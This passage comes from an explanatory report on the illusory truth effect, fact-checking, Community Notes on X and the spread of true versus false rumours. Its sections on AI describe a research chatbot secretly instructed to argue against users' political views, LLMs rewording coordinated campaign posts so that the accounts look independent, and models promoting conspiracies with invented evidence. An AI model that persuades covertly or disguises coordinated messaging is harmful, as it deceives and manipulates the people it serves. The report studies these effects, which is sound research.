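The effect was weaker for news headlines, at 0.17, than for the trivia-like statements that most experiments use, at 0.41. Ye and colleagues suggest that social media posts may make readers wary. Researchers also usually choose trivia that people can't easily judge, so repetition can have more influence on what they believe.

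### Why a familiar statement seems truer

The most common explanation is that repetition makes a sentence easier to take in, and readers who don't notice why it is easier may treat the ease as a sign that the sentence is true. Hassan and Barber cite experiments without repetition in which people rated statements as truer when the type was easy to read or the speaker was easy to understand. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, and the effect reversed. This suggests that people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth and can learn to treat it differently.

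A simpler explanation is that people may recognise a statement and assume they learned it from a reliable source. Familiarity is hard to separate from ease, because repetition makes a statement both more familiar and easier to process.

A third explanation, the *referential theory*, is that repeated statements seem true because they agree with what is already in memory. Someone who reads that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days forms a link between giraffes and that number. On a second reading, the statement seems to fit something the person knows, even though it fits only because of the earlier reading. The theory predicts that a repeated statement should also seem truer when it is reworded, as long as its meaning stays the same. Ye and colleagues found that rewording did not reliably weaken the effect, though only 16 of their 366 results involved rewording. Ease of processing can also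 explain this finding, since ideas become easier to process when people meet them again.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using false statements such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on people who don't know the answer.

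Fazio and colleagues then compared two accounts of how people decide whether a claim is true. In the first, people search their memory and rely on how easy the claim feels to process only if they find nothing. In the second, people rely on that feeling of ease first and search their memory only if it is absent. The second account fitted the data better. This makes it harder for truth to win out, because people can know a claim is false and still not use what they know.

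*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. Improved versions of the two models fitted existing data about equally well, so the researchers ran a new experiment that included absurd statements, where the two accounts make different predictions. If ease comes first, repetition should increase belief in absurd statements as much as in plausible ones. Repetition raised belief by 0.17 standard deviations for absurd statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths, and the account in which knowledge comes first fitted far better. In a second experiment, hints that brought the relevant facts to mind made participants much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore seems to limit the effect without removing it.

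In both experiments, repetition increased belief in true statements more than in false ones. In the second, the increase for false statements could have been due to chance. Ye and colleagues also found a larger average effect for true statements (0.46) than for false ones (0.33), but the difference was not reliable once they allowed for other differences between studies. If the difference is real, repetition gives true statements a slight advantage when true and false statements are repeated equally often.

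Repetition can make even very implausible statements seem truer. People who had seen claims like "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times still rated them as false, but slightly truer than new ones. About half of the participants showed no increase or a decrease.

Conspiracy theories are a more practical test than trivia. In an earlier experiment, repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy theories. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) suspected that the conspiracy theories had been less believable to start with. They matched 36 conspiracy theories with 36 equally believable false trivia statements and tested 296 American adults. On a scale from 1 to 6, repetition raised the average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. Their main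 analysis found no significant difference between these increases. People seem to have no special protection against repeated conspiracy theories, but even after repetition, the average person still thought the theories were probably false.

Holding the opposite view does not fully protect people from this effect either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports one example.

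### How much each repetition adds

Someone with enough money can repeat a false claim far more often than most experiments do. Hassan and Barber therefore showed 57 young adults some statements once and others 9, 18 or 27 times, and asked them a week later how true each one was. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for those seen once before, 4.78 for those seen nine times and 4.87 for those seen 27 times. The first exposure produced about half of the total increase, and the difference between nine and 27 exposures could be chance. All the statements were true, but participants mostly didn't know that.

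Because the effect of repetition levels off, one side gains only so much by repeating its claim more often than the other. In this experiment, people rated a claim they had seen 27 times 0.61 points truer than one they had seen once, which is about the same as the difference between seeing a claim once and never seeing it. A campaign would therefore gain more by reaching people who have never heard its claim than by repeating it to people who have. The greatest danger is that many people will see the false version of a claim and never the true one.

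Too much repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which readers saw a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared between one and seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust and offset some of the gain.

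The effect of repetition is also small compared with the difference between true and false statements. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, people rated true statements 33 points more accurate than false ones on average, while repetition added about 3 points to the ratings of true statements and 4 to those of false ones. The 33-point gap would shrink if the false statements were less obvious. Still, repetition can decide whether people believe a claim only when they have little else to judge it by.

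### Warnings and attention to accuracy

Repetition sways people least if they think about a claim's accuracy when they first see it. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at 0.47 standard deviations when people had first read the statements passively and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. The effect fell to 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, when people had first judged whether each statement was true. This protection seems to disappear after about two days.

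General warnings had much less effect. Telling people beforehand that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, and neither did a warning just before the final ratings. Information about particular statements worked better. When people first encountered a statement with some sign that it was false, they later rated it, on average, slightly less true than new statements.

Someone scrolling through a feed probably reads more like the passive readers than like those who stopped to judge every statement, and may not see a claim again until long after any protection has worn off.

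### When familiarity is a sensible guide

Defenders of open discussion can reply that trusting familiar claims is often reasonable. Hassan and Barber call it efficient when most of the information people encounter is correct. Most people believe that the Earth goes around the Sun because they have heard it many times, and they are right. Repetition also helps honest speakers, including health officials who need people to remember their advice.

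Whether treating familiar claims as true works depends on how often true and false claims are repeated. Suppose a person sees 100 unfamiliar claims, 50 true and 50 false, and later sees 30 of the true ones again. The table shows how well familiarity indicates truth as more of the false ones are repeated too.

| False claims that come up again | Share of repeated claims that are true | Share of claims met only once that are true |
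|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 75% (30 of 40) | 33% (20 of 60) |
| 30 of 50 | 50% (30 of 60) | 50% (20 of 40) |
| 45 of 50 | 40% (30 of 75) | 80% (20 of 25) |

In the first row, someone who trusts familiar claims does well. In the second, familiar claims are no more likely to be true than unfamiliar ones, and in the third they are less likely to be true. Only the repetition of false claims differs between the rows, while the number of true claims and how often they are repeated stay the same. A person who cannot check the claims cannot tell which row describes their situation.

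There is little sign that people trust familiarity less in unreliable surroundings, though doing so could help them cope. Ye and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer by about the same amount whatever share of the statements in an experiment was true. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that repetition raised truth ratings whether participants saw few or many statements labelled as advertising. People also rely on repetition most when they lack relevant knowledge or can't easily recall it, according to work cited in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, and that is when they are least able to notice that repetition is misleading them.

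People can change the habit of treating ease as a sign of truth, as they did in the experiment where they learned to associate ease with falsehood. But they probably need feedback to do so, just as participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed to see the right answers before they stopped trusting a bad adviser.

### Repeated and reworded claims made with AI

AI makes it easier to repeat a claim without appearing to. Social media campaigns often post the same text from many accounts, which readers may recognise as coordinated. An LLM can reword the text hundreds of ways, so the accounts look independent.

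Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, compared copying posts with rewording them, using 1,200 participants. They took copied posts from two real campaigns and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reword them. One campaign claimed that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen, and the other that a group of elites was exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants saw the copied posts, some the reworded ones and some control posts.

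Neither reworded nor copied posts reliably increased belief. Reworded posts raised belief in the exact claims by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, which could have been chance. Participants had mostly rejected the claims from the start, so this was a hard test for repetition. Reworded posts made people think that slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign's story. Copied posts had no significant effect on this, and people became less willing to share the copied posts. However, when Dash and colleagues compared the two kinds of posts directly, most differences were not significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, reworded posts raised belief more among Republicans than among Democrats.

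Repetition affects pictures as well as words. *Registered report* (Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues, 2026) found that people judged images they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated.

LLMs respond to repetition too inconsistently to stand in for people in tests of such campaigns. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which collected 336,000 ratings from four small models, reports that repetition raised one model's truth ratings and all of another's ratings, including those for interest and importance. Repetition slightly lowered the third model's truth ratings, and slightly raised the fourth's while its other ratings fell.

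### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A chatbot that people use every day could also repeat a message to them for weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions for eight weeks. This version argued briefly against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary version for those eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

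The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although the broader measure of opinion showed a small effect that was barely statistically significant.

The result was weak partly because the chatbot seldom raised basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged talk about economics, the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered it. But among those who did hear the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

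This is good evidence that a company could not easily shift opinion by slipping an occasional argument into ordinary chats, but much weaker evidence about repetition. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. That difference is small compared with the 27 repetitions in Hassan and Barber's experiment. The chatbot also fitted its arguments to each conversation instead of repeating one statement, and participants reported their support for a policy, not whether a factual claim was true. The illusory truth effect could therefore be as strong as the laboratory results suggest and still not show up in this study.

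The open conversation had advantages besides its arguments. It was longer, and Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, with no later survey to see whether it lasted. Even so, the gap fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that models persuade mainly by supplying information. A passing mention gives a person little to think about, while a full conversation can supply reasons, true or false.

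## How well corrections work and how long they last

Giving someone reasons in conversation can also weaken a false belief they already hold. The third premise is that refuted claims lose their influence on people who accept the refutation. For truth to win out in practice, a correction has to change the false belief, undo its effects on other judgements, and arrive before people act on the belief. Corrections usually reduce false beliefs, at least for a while, but often leave some of those effects. On X, the platform with the best public data, most people who see a false post never see a correction attached to it.

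### The warehouse fire

In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published an experiment that became the standard test of whether people can drop a claim they know is false. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated it online with the same text. Participants read a news report about a warehouse fire in 15 short messages. The sixth message implied that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders there. For one group, the thirteenth message said that the warehouse had held no such materials. A second group read this correction and then a message suggesting arson, and a third read no correction.

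Participants then answered questions such as "Why did the fire spread so quickly?" Answers that blamed the gas cylinders counted as relying on the false claim. In the original experiment, people kept giving such answers even when they remembered the correction. This is the *continued influence effect*, in which a claim still affects people's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false.

In the repeat, with 78 participants, the correction clearly reduced the number of answers that relied on the false claim. The sample was too small to show whether mentioning arson helped further. The repeat also had no group that never read about the paint and gas, so it can't show how much the claim still influenced people after the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarizes experiments that did include such a group, in which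 corrections lowered people's reliance on a false claim, but often not to the level of people who never saw it.

### Two explanations of continued influence

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in a person's understanding of what happened. The paint and gas explain the explosions and why the fire spread. Without them the story no longer makes sense, and people may prefer a wrong explanation to none. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, and in most experiments it does, though the false claim often keeps some influence. False claims should also be hardest to correct when they explain something. Johnson and Seifert, in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, found that discredited information kept its influence when it explained what caused the events in an account.

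The other explanation is failed retrieval. A person remembers both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically and recalling the correction takes effort. This fits experiments in which familiar claims kept influencing people more after being corrected. If it is right, repeating a falsehood would make it harder to correct as well as more believable.

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the two explanations against each other. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that no evidence incriminated the company. The claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some participants learned the source just before reading each statement, and others learned it only afterwards.

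When participants knew the sources in advance, the claim had more influence if its source was credible and less if the retraction's source was credible. When they learned about the sources afterwards, credibility made no difference, even though they had this information well before their final judgements. If the problem lay only in retrieval, late information should still have helped. The result therefore favours the first explanation, although Hey and colleagues also found some effects that it can't explain alone. The result also suggests that discovering later that a source was unreliable may do little to undo what people learned from it.

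### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give very different averages depending on which corrections they include. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018) pooled 65 studies and found a moderate average effect, equivalent to about 0.75 standard deviations. But the effect was about 1.1 for claims researchers made up for an experiment and only about 0.3 for claims already circulating. People have had longer to build circulating claims into their other beliefs and may have more reason to defend them.

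The average was lower still for false claims about science. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín (2023) estimated it at 0.19 standard deviations, not clearly different from zero. Detailed corrections worked better, according to the summary of their work in *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions* (2023). The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also recommends explaining in detail why a claim is wrong, and reports that a correction's tone seems to matter little.

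Those figures measure how much a correction achieves. A separate meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky measured how much a claim still influences people after it has been corrected, and found an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations on average. The remaining influence is therefore usually small, at least soon after the correction. It would matter most where there are many false claims about the same person or group, because the small effects could add up.

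### Whether corrections backfire

For about a decade, many researchers and journalists worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) gave participants mock news articles that contained a misleading political claim, followed in some versions by a correction. Conservatives who read the correction that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to believe that it did. This *backfire effect* would seriously undermine the claim that truth wins out, because refuting a falsehood would strengthen belief in it among the people most inclined to believe it.

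Later research mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, choosing polarized issues on which backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired.

The illusory truth effect suggested that corrections might backfire in another way. A correction usually repeats the false claim, so it might make the claim familiar to people who had never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports no such effect among participants who saw only the correction, either immediately or a week later. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* also failed to reproduce an earlier report of backfire. Connor Desai and Reimers cite work in which corrections that restated the false claim worked better than those that avoided it.

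People can still react against an attempt to persuade them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that some participants became more committed to a policy position after a chatbot appealed to values that went against it, though the chatbot was not correcting a false belief.

### How long fact-checks last

In 2021, Porter and Wood published tests of 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing a false claim once had raised belief by less than 0.07 points. The fact-checks presumably had the larger effect because many participants already half believed the claims.

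Corrections can also fade quickly. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, seeing a correction explained 49% of the variation in how much participants relied on the false claim, after setting aside the effects of other factors. A week later, it explained 7%. The share explained by seeing the false claim fell less, from 43% to 15%. If that pattern is general, people who saw both the claim and its correction may slowly come to rely on the claim more again. This doesn't contradict Porter and Wood, who used different measures, because a fact-check can lose much of its strength and still have a detectable effect after two weeks.

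### When the belief goes but the attitude stays

Even after a correction completely removes a false belief, that belief may still affect a person's opinions. The political scientist Emily Thorson showed this with an article containing a false claim about a political candidate. One group read the claim and a correction, another read only the claim, and a third read neither. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who had read both still rated the candidate lower than people who had read neither. Thorson calls these lingering attitudes *belief echoes*.

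The theory of the marketplace of ideas assumes that people who discard a false claim return to the attitudes they had before. Thorson and Stohler, in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, argue that this assumption is undermined when a false claim keeps affecting attitudes after it has been corrected. A candidate can then lose votes because of an accusation that every voter knows is false. An accuser who expects a prompt and convincing correction may still find it worthwhile to lie.

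Thorson and Stohler propose asking whether a falsehood substantially interferes with people's ability to connect their values to their political choices. They think most belief echoes fall short of that, and they don't conclude that governments should ban the lies that cause them. A small echo, such as a slightly lower opinion of a candidate, may not change anybody's vote.

*Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting false beliefs about vaccines did not necessarily make people more willing to get vaccinated. They may have had other reasons for refusing, or may have used the false belief to justify a decision they had already made.

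### Community Notes on X

In these experiments, everyone assigned to see a correction saw it. On social media, somebody has to write the correction and get it to the people reading the false claim. X, formerly Twitter, does this with Community Notes, which are short notes with sources that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

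A note needs more than a simple majority of favorable ratings to appear. The algorithm treats each rating as a combination of how generous the rater is, how helpful the note is in general, and how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. It estimates viewpoints from raters' past disagreements, and these estimates largely follow the left-right divide. If only left-leaning raters like a note, the algorithm attributes their approval to the note's slant, and the general helpfulness score stays low. X displays a note only if this score passes a threshold, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

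This procedure selects notes that people with different views accept, whether or not they are true. A true note that one side rejects will not appear. Still, the selected notes often seem to be true, since an analysis of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate.

Community notes greatly reduce sharing once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 with proposed notes. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had been spreading in the same way but never received one. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected without it. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%.

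The gap between these figures comes from the delay before a note appears. Judging by these figures, about three quarters of the reposts a post would have received, and about 60% of its views, came before the note. The table shows how much timing mattered.

| Time between post and note, in the study by Slaughter and colleagues | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
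| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get notes quickly may differ in other ways from posts that get them later, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. Posts also got more views and replies than expected after very late notes, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped reading.

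Reposts are also an imperfect measure of belief. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people may still believe a post but become less willing to support it in public, as the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories suggested.

Most proposed Community Notes on X never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to July 2024 and found that X had displayed only 10.0% of them. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared as more ratings came in. For posts that got a helpful note, the median wait was 15.3 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025).

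Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, Community Notes on X still failed to flag about 93% of the false election claims examined by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). The midterms were the first nationwide elections since Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that the amateurs who write Meta's notes behaved differently from the professionals they replaced.

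### Notes written by AI

AI could help corrections appear sooner and cover more posts, and it already writes many of the notes on X. The platform has allowed AI note writers since September 2025, though human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these AI writers, which their team at X built. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, the AI's note came first 60% of the time. The total number of notes displayed each day, including those by humans and AI, rose by 86% in about a year.

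Independent evidence suggests that volunteers like AI-written notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and published 1,614 notes on X over three months. Volunteers on the left, right and centre rated these notes more highly than human ones. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller at the extremes. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no authoritative source to cite.

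But X displayed only 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. A good correction can therefore go undisplayed because it arrives later, while a worse one is shown.

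Human raters are now a bottleneck. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of notes submitted grew by a factor of 1.59 while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. The AI writer at X tries to save ratings by deleting its own notes when early ratings, sometimes only three ratings, suggest that they won't be approved. But this may also remove accurate notes on divisive subjects before enough people have considered them.

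Community Notes also depends more on one company than it used to. DiResta (2026) notes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Volunteers can reject what these AI writers produce, but they can only approve corrections that have been proposed.

### Conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs

A conversation with an AI can change beliefs much more than a short note is likely to. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory explain their evidence to an LLM, which then answered it point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The later experiments that compared promoting conspiracy theories with debunking them studied undecided people instead.

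Costello, Pennycook and Rand then tried to find out why it worked. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, whose average belief in their chosen theory started above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation in *Just the Facts* | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
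| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Removing facts and arguments was the only change that greatly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead. The experiment could detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may matter a little. In the second experiment, a newer model reduced belief by 14.6 points. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on dialogue.

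This result supports the claim that truth wins out, because it suggests that many people hold conspiracy beliefs partly because nobody has given them a detailed answer. It also fits the finding that detailed corrections work best. But the experiment didn't test whether the evidence had to be true to persuade people, and models in earlier experiments successfully promoted conspiracies with invented evidence. Most participants also remained believers. Among those who started above the midpoint of the scale in the second experiment, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something unrelated.

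A correction based on facts should be harder to make just after an event, when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an LLM lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with talking about something unrelated. It also lowered belief by 5.6 to 6.5 points more than reading a list of the known facts did.

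After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence and more on the point that missing information doesn't prove a plot. The conversation made people less confident in the conspiracy theory but didn't increase their trust in the official explanation. That may have been the right response, since there was hardly any official explanation to trust.

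Costello and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether conversations with a debunking model protected people from later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, participants who had talked to the model were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no clear effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church, though participants who had talked to the model scored about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

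### Correcting a claim before people meet it

Another way to deal with delay is to refute a claim in advance, which researchers call *pre-bunking*. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology tested AI-written pre-bunking articles on 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 American election (Savat, 2026, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*). Participants read either a short pre-bunking article about a rumour, such as one about hacked voting machines, or a neutral article. They then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a ten-point scale among those who had read the neutral article, but fell slightly among those who had read the pre-bunking one. A week later, the benefit had shrunk but not disappeared.

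General warnings about a source may work less well than refuting specific claims. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that discrediting AI as a source beforehand didn't significantly reduce people's reliance on AI-generated misinformation, but refuting the misinformation afterwards did. Pre-bunking seems to need specific facts, so somebody has to predict the rumour. Prediction is easier for election fraud, where similar rumours return every few years, than for an unexpected event such as an assassination.

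### An example: combining reach, effect and durability

How much a correction helps depends on what share of a false claim's believers it reaches, what share of those it persuades, and what share of those stay persuaded until they have to make a decision. Multiplying the three shares gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. The table illustrates this for 1,000 believers, and most of its numbers are assumptions.

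| Illustrative case | Reach | Effect | Durability | Believers corrected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary note | 6% | 50% | 50% | 15 |
| Note that persuades everyone who sees it | 6% | 100% | 50% | 30 |
| Note that persuades everyone, permanently | 6% | 100% | 100% | 60 |
| Ordinary note that reaches ten times as many people | 60% | 50% | 50% | 150 |
| AI conversation | 2% | 22% | 100% | 4 |

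The 6% reach is based on the 2023 data from X, where about 17% of the posts studied received a note and about 37% of the views of those posts came after the note appeared. Multiplying the two gives 6%, assuming that all posts are equally popular and every view is from a different person. The 22% effect of an AI conversation is based on *Just the Facts*. It is roughly the share of believers who moved below the midpoint after that conversation, minus the share who did so after an unrelated one. The estimate of how long the effect lasts is based on the 2024 experiment, where it lasted at least two months.

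In this example, even a perfect note does less good than an ordinary one that reaches ten times as many people. An AI conversation would have to reach about 7% of the people who believe a conspiracy theory to match the ordinary note. The researchers recruited and paid their participants, and nobody has shown that that many believers would choose to discuss the theory with a system designed to change their minds.

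## Whether true or false claims spread further

The fourth premise is that true claims spread at least as well as false ones. If a false claim doesn't spread far, it matters less that its correction reaches few people. The best-known evidence, from Twitter (now X), goes against this premise, at least for rumours. But most people see few outright falsehoods, and accurate stories that leave a false impression may mislead far more people.

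### Rumours on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed 2,448 rumours that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had examined. They found tweets posted up to the end of 2016 that made each claim, and traced the retweets. An original tweet and all its retweets form a *cascade*. One rumour can have many cascades, because people often post the same claim independently. Of the 126,285 cascades in the data, 82,605 carried false claims, 24,409 carried true ones and the rest carried claims that were partly true and partly false.

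About 61% of the false cascades and 75% of the true ones never got a retweet. The difference was greatest among the largest cascades, where the largest false one involved 46,895 users and the largest true one 1,649. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 users, though this figure is based on only the handful that reached that many.

False claims spread further even though the people sharing them had fewer followers and were less active. After adjusting for these differences, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a retweet were 71% higher for a false claim than for a true or mixed one. Posting from a verified account had a larger effect, raising the odds about fourfold.

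Automated accounts don't seem to explain the result. When Vosoughi and colleagues removed the accounts that a detection program classed as bots, false claims still spread further than true ones. Stricter filters did narrow the gap. One that classed 54% of all accounts as bots reduced the difference in cascade depth by roughly 70%. A filter that strict almost certainly removes many real people too, so this reduction is hard to interpret.

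Novelty may be part of the explanation. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours differed more than true ones from the tweets that their sharers could have seen in the previous 60 days. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. If it did, false claims would have a built-in advantage, because someone who invents a story can make it as surprising as they like, while an honest reporter is limited to what happened.

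### Claims that nobody checks

Fact-checkers examine claims that somebody doubts. They rarely check a football score or a routine report of a parliamentary vote, so the study compared false rumours with true ones and left out most ordinary news.

Vosoughi and colleagues partly answered this objection. They used software to detect stories spreading on Twitter and had three students investigate 169 rumours that none of the six fact-checking organisations had covered. False rumours again spread further than true ones. The result therefore doesn't depend on which rumours fact-checkers pick, but it is still weak evidence about ordinary reporting.

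Other evidence is more mixed. Vosoughi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares each than false ones. They consider it inconclusive because it was smaller than their own study and ended before false news became more common. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers Chilean Twitter during mass protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, found that true and false claims had cascades of similar average size (485 and 457). False claims still spread faster, reaching 3,000 users in two hours, compared with six hours for true claims.

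### Comparing cascades of the same size

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than truth. Depth is the length of the longest chain of retweets, and breadth is the largest number of users at any one step of the chain. These findings overlap, because depth and breadth both tend to grow with the size of a cascade. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) therefore compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, and the differences in shape disappeared.

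A small example shows how size alone can produce such differences. Suppose ten false and ten true claims spread in cascades of either two or four people, including the original poster. A cascade of two always has a depth of 1. Suppose cascades of four average a depth of 2, whether the claim is true or false.

| Invented example | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cascades of two people | 5 | 8 |
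| Cascades of four people | 5 | 2 |
| Average depth of all ten | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average depth of the cascades of four | 2 | 2 |

False claims look deeper on average, but only because more of them reached four people.

False claims still produced larger cascades in this reanalysis, so it doesn't support the premise. It suggests that true and false claims spread in much the same way, except that people are more likely to pass on the false ones. Juul shows in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that simple epidemic models behave like this. A more infectious disease causes more large outbreaks, but outbreaks of a given size have the same range of shapes however infectious the disease is.

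Small differences in how readily people pass on a claim can greatly change how far it spreads. If each person who shares a claim prompts *R* further shares on average, and *R* is below 1, the expected number of people who share it is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*). A claim with an *R* of 0.8 is shared by five people on average, and one with an *R* of 0.9 by ten. A slight reluctance to share false claims could therefore halve their spread. By contrast, Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* reports Ugander's view that flagging stories with long chains of sharing would slow true and false news equally.

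The measurements of shape are also less certain than those of size. Researchers could measure size by counting the users in a cascade, but to measure shape they had to infer who had retweeted whom, because Twitter credited every retweet to the original post. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

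### How much falsehood people see

Retweets show what people pass on, but most people on social media read much more than they share. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and estimated what appeared in each person's feed (*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, 2019). They counted as fake news anything published by sites that look like news outlets but lack the usual procedures for getting facts right.

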